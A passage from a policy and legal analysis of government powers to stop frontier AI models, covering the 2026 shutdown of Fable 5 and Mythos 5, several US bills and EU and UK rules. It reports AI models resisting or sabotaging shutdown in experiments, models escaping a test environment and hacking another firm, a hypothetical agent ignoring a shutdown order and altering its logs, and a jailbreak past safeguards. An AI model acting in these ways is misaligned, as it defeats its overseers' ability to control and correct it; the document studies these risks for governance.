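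Anthropic deserves some criticism too. A Lawfare article argues that things went wrong when the company dismissed the government's concerns, and reports an official's claim that Anthropic had earlier refused to delay the launch. In the three recent aviation emergencies, a manufacturer or airline acted before the regulator did. A company that had publicly warned about its model's abilities could have accepted a short pause while it examined Amazon's report. But if the government gave Anthropic only 90 minutes and no details, the company had very little to examine. This can't be settled without a record of the calls.

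More than 80 security experts, led by Alex Stamos, called the shutdown reckless because defenders lost a tool while attackers could turn to others. Krikorian, chief technology officer of the browser company Mozilla, writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that its Firefox team had used an earlier Mythos model to fix 271 bugs in a single release. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that the same model completed a simulated cyberattack in three of ten attempts, compared with two for GPT-5.5. Krikorian accepts that the danger was real but objects that there was no published threshold, no written technical finding and no way to contest the decision.

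The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus was less sympathetic to Anthropic. He said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). This explains why officials took the threat seriously, but it is not evidence that this jailbreak was dangerous.

Some people suspected that the order was motivated by a grudge against Anthropic. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Sacks denied any connection, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). The government soon requested restrictions on a rival's model, which suggests that the order was not only about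 Anthropic. But because the order contained no reasons, nobody could rule out an improper motive.

The order also upset allies. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that allied governments had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. Unlike foreign aviation regulators after a US grounding, these governments could not decide for themselves when to restore access, because Anthropic controlled the only copies and was bound by American law.

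### What it took to lift the order

On 26 June Lutnick lifted part of the restrictions. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), and Lutnick could change it at any time. The model with fewer safeguards returned first, which makes sense because its users were known.

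The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports a post on X in which Sacks named fixing the jailbreak as the condition for lifting the order. The passage of the letter that set out the licence requirement gave no such condition, only the words "until further notice".

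The final terms covered much more than the jailbreak. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, to tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for government testing. It also began drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's discovery would presumably have scored low on the first criterion, because other models could do the same.

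According to Lutnick, quoted in Rinehart (2026), *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models. The inclusion of future models matters most. The government had stopped two products over a particular flaw, and it restored them in return for a say over products that did not exist yet. The NRC also demanded broad changes before it let Peach Bottom restart, but in that case the problem was the plant's management.

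### The order beside nuclear and aviation orders

| | June 2026 letter | NRC immediately effective order | FAA emergency directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Legally, a risk of military-intelligence use; in practice, a reported jailbreak | A hazard or wilful violation, with reasons in the order | An unsafe condition likely in other aircraft of the same design |
| Proof | No published standard | Adequate evidence | Substantial evidence, if an owner goes to court |
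| Review | Narrow claims in court, perhaps reconsideration by BIS | NRC judges, generally within 15 days | A federal appeals court |
| Release | Not specified | Set by the NRC, sometimes in the order itself | Inspection or repair by a method the FAA approves |

The evidence might have been good enough for the NRC, because researchers at a reputable company had demonstrated a way past the safeguards and a reasonably cautious person would believe them. But the NRC's staff would also have needed adequate evidence that the problem was too urgent to wait, and they would have had to defend that evidence to judges within a few weeks. Anthropic could have filed its tests of rival models in reply, whereas under export law it had nobody independent to show them to.

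The FAA also acts on limited evidence and without a hearing, but its directives identify the hazard, so the owner and manufacturer can start on the problem at once. Lutnick's silence may have lost the government both time and goodwill, because Anthropic could hardly fix a flaw that nobody had properly described to it.

### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

On 26 June, the day Mythos partly returned, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It had planned a wider launch but limited it at the government's request. OpenAI told officials which partners were taking part, and said that it did not want this kind of access process to become the "long-term default", as Fortune (2026) reported. The administration cleared a broad release on 7 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and OpenAI scheduled it for 9 July. The request delayed public access by 13 days without any legal order.

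The White House completed the voluntary framework by its early August deadline, an official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August it presented the framework to leading AI companies. They agreed to it, but the administration did not plan to publish it, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) points out that companies that were not at the presentation may not volunteer for a process they know little about.

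Another Axios *Scoop* (2026), citing sources who had attended briefings, reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art". The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. In September, a third Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that companies still had questions about how to approach the government, who would review their models and which models counted. One source summed up the definition as "you know what I mean". By contrast, an airline that receives an FAA directive can check the model and serial numbers to see whether it applies to its aircraft.

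### Does the United States now license frontier models?

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the June executive order in practice created an involuntary approval system, and that nobody, including the administration, knows what approval requires. Rinehart, at a conservative think tank, calls it an "ad hoc licensing regime". The Center for American Progress, on the left, reaches much the same conclusion. It accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants Congress to require disclosure and court review when that happens.

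The claim is only partly right in the strict legal sense. For 18 days, Anthropic needed a licence to let foreigners use Fable 5. OpenAI never needed one for GPT-5.6 and could have refused the government's request without breaking any law that officials had invoked.

But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler said companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the voluntary path. A company is not entirely free to refuse a request from an agency that can switch off its main product, and the threat works even if a court would eventually have ruled the letter unlawful.

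The arrangement is in some ways harsher than a real licence. AI companies have none of the protections that section 558(c) gives a reactor owner, such as a warning and a chance to comply. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models under a statute with a transparent and fair process. Amodei published a proposal along these lines two days before Lutnick's letter arrived.

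## Stop powers in frontier AI bills and proposals

The Commerce Department used export law against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 because no statute let officials stop a dangerous AI model. Members of Congress have since written several bills that would create such a power, but none is law. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

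In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious proposals for frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. A fourth, narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, deals almost entirely with shutdowns. Only the MONITOR Act would make companies get a licence before releasing a model. Under the FRONTIER and Kill Switch bills, a company can release any model until an official finds a reason to stop it.

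### The FRONTIER Act's two-stage order

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. They took it from a 269-page discussion draft that was seven weeks old, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

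The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: helping someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

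The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which is less demanding than the usual meaning of "imminent". The risk has to exist now or soon, but the disaster itself could be months away. Under this definition, the NRC staff who voted on Davis-Besse would not have needed to expect an accident before 16 February. A court might read "imminent" more strictly, because it adds very little if the definition is taken literally.

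The Fable jailbreak shows how hard the definition could be to apply. For a weapon to count, the model must give help that is "not publicly available", and Anthropic could have pointed to rival models that found the same software flaws. The department could have replied that the bill's separate exception for information the public can get elsewhere does not count anything that comes from another general-purpose AI model. The argument might not have mattered, because minor flaws that were already known seem unlikely to cause $1 billion of damage.

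The Secretary can act in two stages, starting with a provisional order that needs only a preliminary determination that the risk exists and lasts for up to 45 days. The Secretary must normally warn the developer first and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger is too close for that, the Secretary can skip the warning but must explain why in writing when delivering the order. This procedure closely follows the general rule for licences in section 558(c), although the bill does not license models.

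A final order needs a full written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time. No such limit applied to the 737 MAX grounding, which lasted 20 months without a scheduled review. The Secretary also cannot issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different.

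Both kinds of order bind the developer on delivery. They must describe the danger with reasonable particularity, set a timetable for compliance, state the criteria for lifting the order and, if the developer could fix the problem, describe the fix. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets the criteria or the risk has passed, and must answer a request to lift it within 14 days; Anthropic received none of these protections in June.

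The rules on technical evidence require the Secretary to prepare a technical assessment, using the department's published methods, before making a full finding. The requirement applies only if the department has published methods, so a Secretary who publishes none never has to do the assessment.

### Who reviews a FRONTIER order

A developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing on a provisional order. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request, and has the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define "adequate evidence", which is the NRC's phrase, so courts would probably look to how the NRC has used it. Unlike an NRC licensee, the developer is entitled to all the information the department relied on.

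Review is less independent here than in nuclear and aviation regulation. The Secretary makes the final decision and may assign the hearing to an officer the Secretary has chosen. NRC judges also work for the agency whose orders they review, but they are a standing body that publishes its own decisions. The NTSB, which reviews the FAA's emergency certificate actions, is a separate agency.

No court can review a provisional order before a final one exists, unless the developer argues that the law itself is unconstitutional. If the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse after 45 days, it seems no court could ever rule on whether the facts justified it. The June order lasted 18 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same shutdown would have come with reasons, but it could have ended before the hearing decision or any chance to go to court.

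The timetable also raises the problem in *Barry v. Barchi*, where a suspended horse trainer's hearing could have come too late to help. A developer that asks for a hearing on the tenth day of a 45-day order might not get a decision until the fortieth. Developers can avoid some of this delay by asking at once, and the Court might allow more time when many lives are at stake. Still, it is hard to see why Commerce needs 30 days when the NRC's judges generally aim for 15.

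Once the Secretary issues a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington. The court must set a schedule within 10 days and can overturn the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force unless the court pauses it.

Anyone who violates an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. A wilful violation is a crime, with a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison.

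The bill would also make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block any other action taken on that ground. The clause is clearly aimed at orders like the June letter, but it might not have stopped that one. It applies only when the government acts because of such a risk, and Lutnick's letter cited military-intelligence uses. A future official could likewise cite espionage or trade and argue that the clause does not apply, and the developer would then have to prove the real motive.

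### What the revision changed

The July bill would have stopped states from newly requiring AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, submit to audits or report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the main targets. Overriding state law had been central to the deal. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to join such a bill before he persuaded Trahan.

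Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan's later revision does not override stronger state laws. It keeps a government power to block dangerous models but still sets no binding federal safety standards. The revision is more acceptable to safety advocates, but Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the earlier version, is not formally on it, presumably because of the change on state law. Trahan has said that the two are still talking.

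The change is in line with a letter that a coalition of advocacy groups sent the Senate on 16 September. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), called for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and no weakening of strong state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act meets the demand on state laws but not the one for binding standards. By contrast, a Senate draft reported that month combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

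### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into another AI company's systems (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026).

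The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) gives the stop power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the department's cybersecurity agency and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and companies that offer these systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Officials would have to update these definitions every year.

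The bill's most useful provision would require companies to maintain, before any emergency, the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. Having finer controls already in place could make later orders much less disruptive than the June order, which ended up cutting off Americans too. Officials writing the rules would also have to consider intermediate steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

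The Secretary can issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. One kind of incident is conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage. A covered incident also occurs, even without damage, if a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hides its abilities or actions from a monitor, or causes a "loss-of-control scenario".

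This comes too late for some dangers. If researchers discovered that a model would help anyone make a biological weapon, the Secretary would have to wait until someone had used it and people had died, unless the model had also misbehaved in one of the other ways. By contrast, the FAA can act under aviation law on a defect that is likely to exist in other aircraft. The exception for testing is also a problem, because the bill does not make clear whether it would still apply if a model broke out of a test and did damage outside.

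For other dangers the trigger is too easy to meet. A loss-of-control scenario is one in which the model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, so a coding assistant that deletes a customer's files to make a test pass might qualify. The order must be proportionate to the incident, which should rule out shutting down a whole model over some deleted files, but that requirement leaves a lot to the Secretary's judgement.

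A company that receives an order must preserve the model weights and usage records, tell its users and confirm that it has complied. Officials then verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary has five days to answer. If no answer comes, the bill treats the request as refused. The company can also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days.

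The bill sets no standard of proof, expiry date or release conditions. The Secretary does not have to give the company reasons, although Congress must get a report. A company could remain under a shutdown order indefinitely without knowing what would end it, which was one of the main faults of the June letter.

Penalties run up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. Even the larger penalty may be too small to deter the largest companies. If a model earned $50 million a day, its owner could defy an order, pay the maximum and keep $30 million a day. The Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the order, but the bill has no criminal penalty like the one in the FRONTIER Act.

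### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Democratic Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The Act could still be fairer than that approach, because a statute can set out what approval requires and how companies can contest a refusal.

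A licence requirement would make the company satisfy the regulator before release. It would also bring in the protections of section 558(c) by default, along with their exceptions. But approval for release doesn't cover training or internal use. A model can be dangerous during either, and a regulator would need a separate power to stop them.

Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Republican, and Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, are sponsoring the SAFE AI Act. They published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December (Targeted News Service), but had not yet introduced it as a bill. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.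 The act would also allow emergency orders, which Jacobs describes as a targeted power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

The embedded evaluators resemble the NRC's resident inspectors. An evaluator who already knew a company's systems could check a report that a model was evading its controls as quickly as the NRC checked the tip about Peach Bottom. But on-site inspectors can miss a lot, as they did at Peach Bottom, so the evaluators would need to see what happens at night and in projects the company does not mention.

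The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of these proposals that directly addresses the speed of progress. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use the act to ban fully automated AI research.

They call timing the draft's biggest problem. The emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the evaluators are among the delayed measures, the Secretary could stop a model during that time but would have nobody inside the companies to say when to do so. Meanwhile, the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

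### What Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared the AI oversight he wants with the FAA's oversight of aircraft. The company set out its policy in its Advanced AI Framework in June, and in October Politico obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the framework's proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

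Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would examine each company and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

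Many AI safety advocates disliked the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. Four days after Politico's story, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

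Anthropic's draft is weaker than the July FRONTIER Act because its list of dangers is shorter, leaving out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both have the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The complaint that Anthropic's draft would make it harder to stop a model than it is today also applies in part to the FRONTIER Act. Today officials can try to use export law without showing any particular level of danger, and the FRONTIER Act would forbid that when the reason is an imminent catastrophic risk. Replacing a broad and legally doubtful power with a narrower and clearer one may be worthwhile, depending mostly on how high the threshold is.

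The comparison with the FAA also makes the draft look stronger than it is. The FAA approves a design before it carries passengers and can ground it later on little more than suspicion, as it did with the DC-10. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to show an imminent risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. The MONITOR Act is closer to how the FAA works.

OpenAI published its own blueprint on 2 June. It would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law, override the states and strengthen CAISI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). CAISI would evaluate models but could not block their release. A negative evaluation might embarrass a company into delaying a release, or the government might ask for a delay, as it did with GPT-5.6. Anthropic's draft goes further by giving officials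 a narrow legal power.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union already has a stop power in force. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026.

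Before acting, the Commission can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make the provider's promises binding. It must normally give the provider at least 10 working days to respond, though it can skip this if the matter is urgent. A regulator with enough time could reach a well-founded decision this way, but the power is not mainly an emergency one. It also covers only the EU market, so a recall in Europe would not stop an American company from running the model at home.

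In Britain, the proposed stop power is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill covers the security of computer networks and the services that depend on them, so the power would be part of a set of infrastructure rules and would not come with a licence for AI models.

### The four American texts compared

The dashes in the table mark points that Hashim and colleagues do not cover in their comparison of the two newest texts.

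| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | AI Kill Switch Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for models | No | No | Yes, before release | Government standards, with a power to block |
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred | Release without approval, or a dangerous model | Serious and immediate danger, for emergency orders |
| Proof | Adequate evidence | None stated | — | — |
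| Time limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | None | — | — |
| Review | Commerce within 30 days, then a court | Homeland Security within 5 days, and an appeals court | — | — |
| Release conditions | In every order | None stated | — | — |
| Inspectors | Licensed private evaluators at the largest companies | Officials, after an order | Private evaluators | Government evaluators inside companies |

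The FRONTIER Act licenses evaluators instead of models. An evaluator can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately safe, unless it had identified the failure and recommended an adequate remedy. This gives it a reason to speak up that a company's own staff may lack. If it decides that inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years need such an evaluator, but the Secretary can send a stop order to any frontier model developer. For a smaller developer, the Secretary may have to rely on the company's own reports.

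### One incident under three procedures

Suppose a large company rents out an AI agent that manages equipment for 40 electricity suppliers. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, an outside evaluator confirms that the agent ignored an instruction to shut down at one supplier and altered its logs to hide this. Nobody lost power. The evaluator phones the government immediately, officials serve a stop order at 5 p.m. that day, and the company challenges it at 5 p.m. on Tuesday.

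The last column of the next table is for a hypothetical AI regulator that licenses the agent and has a rule copied from the NRC's 10 CFR 2.202. Hours are counted from the evaluator's discovery.

| Hour | FRONTIER Act (July text) | AI Kill Switch Act | Copy of 10 CFR 2.202 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: discovery | Evaluator has 72 hours to refer an imminent risk | Company has 15 days to report | Rule sets no reporting deadline |
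| 8: order served | Provisional order, with a written explanation if there was no warning | Order after consulting two other officials | Order with reasons for immediate effect |
| 32: challenge filed | Company asks for a hearing | Company asks for reconsideration | Company files a motion with evidence |
| 56 | Company could still have asked for a hearing | Last moment to ask for reconsideration | Company could still have filed |
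| 152 | Hearing pending | Secretary must answer, and silence means no | Agency staff must have replied |
| 392 | Hearing may still be pending | Order continues | Judges have generally ruled |
| 752 | Secretary must have decided | Order continues | Order continues unless the agency has lifted it |
| 920 | Order lapses unless a final order has replaced it | Order continues | Order continues unless the agency has lifted it |

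All three procedures can stop the agent on the first day, but only if officials learn of the problem that day. If the evaluator and the company took all the time allowed, the government might find out on Thursday under the FRONTIER Act but more than two weeks later under the Kill Switch Act, a delay that would make a fast order almost pointless.

The order would be easiest to justify under the Kill Switch Act, because the agent interfered with a shutdown instruction, which is a covered incident even though it did no damage. The Secretary of Commerce would need evidence of a material risk of more than 50 serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The Secretary could probably make that case because 40 electricity suppliers use the agent, but the company could reply that the agent had misbehaved at only one of them and had not touched the power supply. Under the copy of section 2.202,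 officials could rely on a potentially hazardous condition and adequate evidence that public safety required immediate action.

Now suppose that at hour 60 the company fixes the problem by putting the shutdown control on separate hardware that the agent cannot reach. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company can ask the Secretary to lift the order, and the Secretary must answer by hour 396. If the order listed that fix as a condition for release, the Secretary has to lift it. Under the Kill Switch Act, the company is four hours too late to ask for reconsideration and would have to go to the appeals court or hope that the Secretary changes the order voluntarily. Under section 2.202, the outcome depends on whether the agency's order named a specific repair, as at Surry, or asked for a plan, as at Peach Bottom.

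The company gets to court soonest under the Kill Switch Act, which appears to allow a petition as soon as the order is issued. Under the copy of section 2.202, it would typically wait about two weeks for the judges to rule before going to court. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have to wait for a final order, probably about a month.

### Could an administration misuse the power?

An administration might use a stop order to punish a company it dislikes or to help a rival. The worry is reasonable, since some people suspected this in June. Three of the four American texts give the decision to the Commerce Department. The President can fire its Secretary at will, and the Secretary's job also includes promoting American business. A Secretary could also misuse the power by ignoring a serious warning about a model from a company the administration favors, and none of the FRONTIER Act's deadlines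 would force a decision.

Foreign governments have a similar objection. Politico noted in July that they were increasingly wary of Washington's control over American models used abroad, and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had reportedly told diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch". A French hospital that relies on an American model would have no say in a FRONTIER or Kill Switch hearing.

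The usual reply to concerns about political misuse is that safeguards make it harder, and the FRONTIER Act has several. The Secretary must give reasons, show adequate evidence and send each order to Congress within three days. But the bill requires the Secretary to publish only final orders, so the public might never learn why a company lost 45 days of business. The more persuasive reply is that officials already have a power to stop models, with almost no safeguards, and used it in June. Rejecting every bill would leave them with that power. A company worried about political misuse should probably prefer the FRONTIER Act to the status quo. It should also want an independent judge to decide within days whether the emergency is real, as happens when the FAA suspends a pilot.

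A related objection is that the triggers are too vague to constrain anyone. The Kill Switch Act's definition of loss of control and the FRONTIER Act's "foreseeable and material risk" are both vague, but nuclear and aviation law rely on terms at least as vague, such as public "interest" and "emergency". Those older powers work tolerably because inspectors and engineers share an understanding, built up over decades of cases, of what a cracked pipe means. Nobody has that understanding yet for a model that gives its monitor false information. Published testing methods would help more than a longer definition, but the FRONTIER Act unfortunately leaves them optional.

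### Do the bills protect the largest companies?

Critics of the discussion draft behind the FRONTIER Act called it a "giveaway to the AI industry and a handful of trillion-dollar companies", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. They objected mainly to its override of state laws. Regulation in general can entrench large firms because they can afford lawyers, auditors and compliance staff that new competitors cannot.

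The July FRONTIER Act addresses the second point fairly well, because its heaviest duties apply only to the largest developers. The Kill Switch Act exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from their models. If anything, these thresholds favour smaller firms. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, one of the bill's sponsors, argued that uniform standards were better than a "fifty-state patchwork". A patchwork probably does burden small companies more than large ones. But that is an argument for good federal standards, and the bill would have removed some state rules without setting binding federal safety standards. The revision addresses this by leaving stronger state laws in place.

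The MONITOR Act is more open to the objection. If every advanced model needs approval, an established company with experienced staff and a good relationship with its evaluator will tend to get it sooner. Something similar happened in aviation, where very few companies can certify a large airliner and the FAA came to depend on Boeing to assess its own designs. A regulator could reduce the problem by setting deadlines for its decisions and charging small applicants less.

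Exempting small firms becomes riskier as training methods become more efficient. The July FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and lets officials raise that threshold but not lower it. If a small company built a dangerous model with less computing power than the threshold, the Secretary would have no power under section 8 to stop it, however strong the evidence.

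## What a stop order against an AI model can and cannot halt

A stop order can bind a company on receipt, but the machinery may take much longer to become safe. Operators can end the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor within seconds by inserting the control rods, but radioactive material in the fuel goes on decaying and producing heat. By a standard approximation, a reactor that has run for a year still produces about 6 per cent of its full power one second after shutdown, 1 per cent after an hour and half a per cent after a day. If full power is 3,000 megawatts of heat, about 30 megawatts remain after an hour, enough to boil away roughly 50 tonnes of water every hour. Operators therefore have to keep cooling the fuel long after the reactor is off. An airliner, by contrast, cannot stop safely in mid-air but needs little attention once it has landed.

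Regulators can make a shutdown order immediately effective and still allow time to carry it out. The NRC gave Peach Bottom 36 hours to reach cold shutdown, and the FAA let 737 MAX aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes what can happen when people stop a machine without leaving it in a safe state. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, with too few hand brakes to hold it. The air brakes helped hold the train until firefighters, called to a fire in the locomotive, shut the locomotive down. The air pressure then leaked away, the train rolled into the town and 47 people died. Canadian and American regulators responded with orders on securing unattended trains.

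A nuclear reactor still produces decay heat after it is shut down, but an AI model produces no more output once its servers stop running it. Its weights stay on disk, so it can be restarted. However, actions the model has already started can continue after it stops. An AI agent consists of a model and an ordinary computer program that turns the model's output into actions, such as sending an email. Perez lists six places to halt an agent: the model, its connections to other tools, the server running the program, the servers running the model, the chips, and the power supply. Different firms often control these, and halting one can leave the others working.

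| Where the model runs | Who must act | How fast | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own data centres | The developer | Under five hours in June 2026 | Customers' agent programs and actions already under way |
| Cloud partners | The developer and each partner | Depends on arrangements made beforehand | The same, plus any copy a partner misses |
| Inside the company only | The developer | Up to an hour after detection, under OpenAI's new rules | Other models, and anything that has already got out |
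| Published or stolen weights | Everyone who holds a copy | No reliable limit | Potentially every copy |

### On the developer's own servers

A stop order is easiest to carry out when one company receives it and can cut off its users, as in the June 2026 switch-off of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

If a model stops after a hospital's purchasing agent has cancelled one supplier's deliveries but before it has booked another's, the cancellations stand and nobody places the new order. The agent may also retry, or switch to another company's model if the hospital has set it up to do so. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state", but Perez points out that it does not define one. The AI Kill Switch Act lists several kinds of shutdown but does not specify the order in which to use them.

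The customer can stop its own use of the model. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, an agent or a company's entire account, and blocks the credentials the agent needs. A regulator could order the developer to stop the model and tell customers to check for half-finished work.

Unlike a reactor, an AI agent might work against the order. In experiments that Perez cites, covering 13 models and more than 100,000 trials, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task. Most were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the developer's standing instructions rather than the user's message. Those tests were artificial, and a more realistic benchmark found shutdown resistance in about 16 per cent of cases. Even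 at that rate, it would be unwise to rely on asking the model to stop. A model's resistance has an effect only if a program carries out what the model writes, so someone can revoke that program's access from outside.

An agent can also obey the wrong person. One agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had copied the owner's display name. A stop channel therefore has to verify who is giving the order.

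### Through cloud partners

Cloud companies also sell access to frontier models from their own data centres. If the developer can switch off every partner's copy remotely, this is hardly different from the first case. Otherwise, the developer needs each partner to act, possibly in several countries.

Stopping every copy then matters as much as stopping quickly. Suppose three cloud companies each run the model in ten regions, and each of the 30 installations has a 99 per cent chance of stopping on time. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one is still running is about one in four, and an official who hears only from the developer might never find out.

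The law does little to coordinate these firms. Under the EU AI Act, a business with reason to think a high-risk system is dangerous must suspend its own use and notify others, but Perez found no duty on anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. A company that substantially modifies such a system can also become its legal provider and take on the duty to act, even though the original developer still runs the underlying model and is better able to do so.

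When the Conficker computer worm spread from late 2008, antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers had to contain it together. One participant said the coalition could not force its members to do anything, because they would quit. Voluntary cooperation might work again, but a regulator would be relying on it during an emergency. Perez proposes a power to send orders directly to cloud companies and other infrastructure providers. This seems sensible as long as each order names the activity to stop, since a data centre may also be running a bank's payment system.

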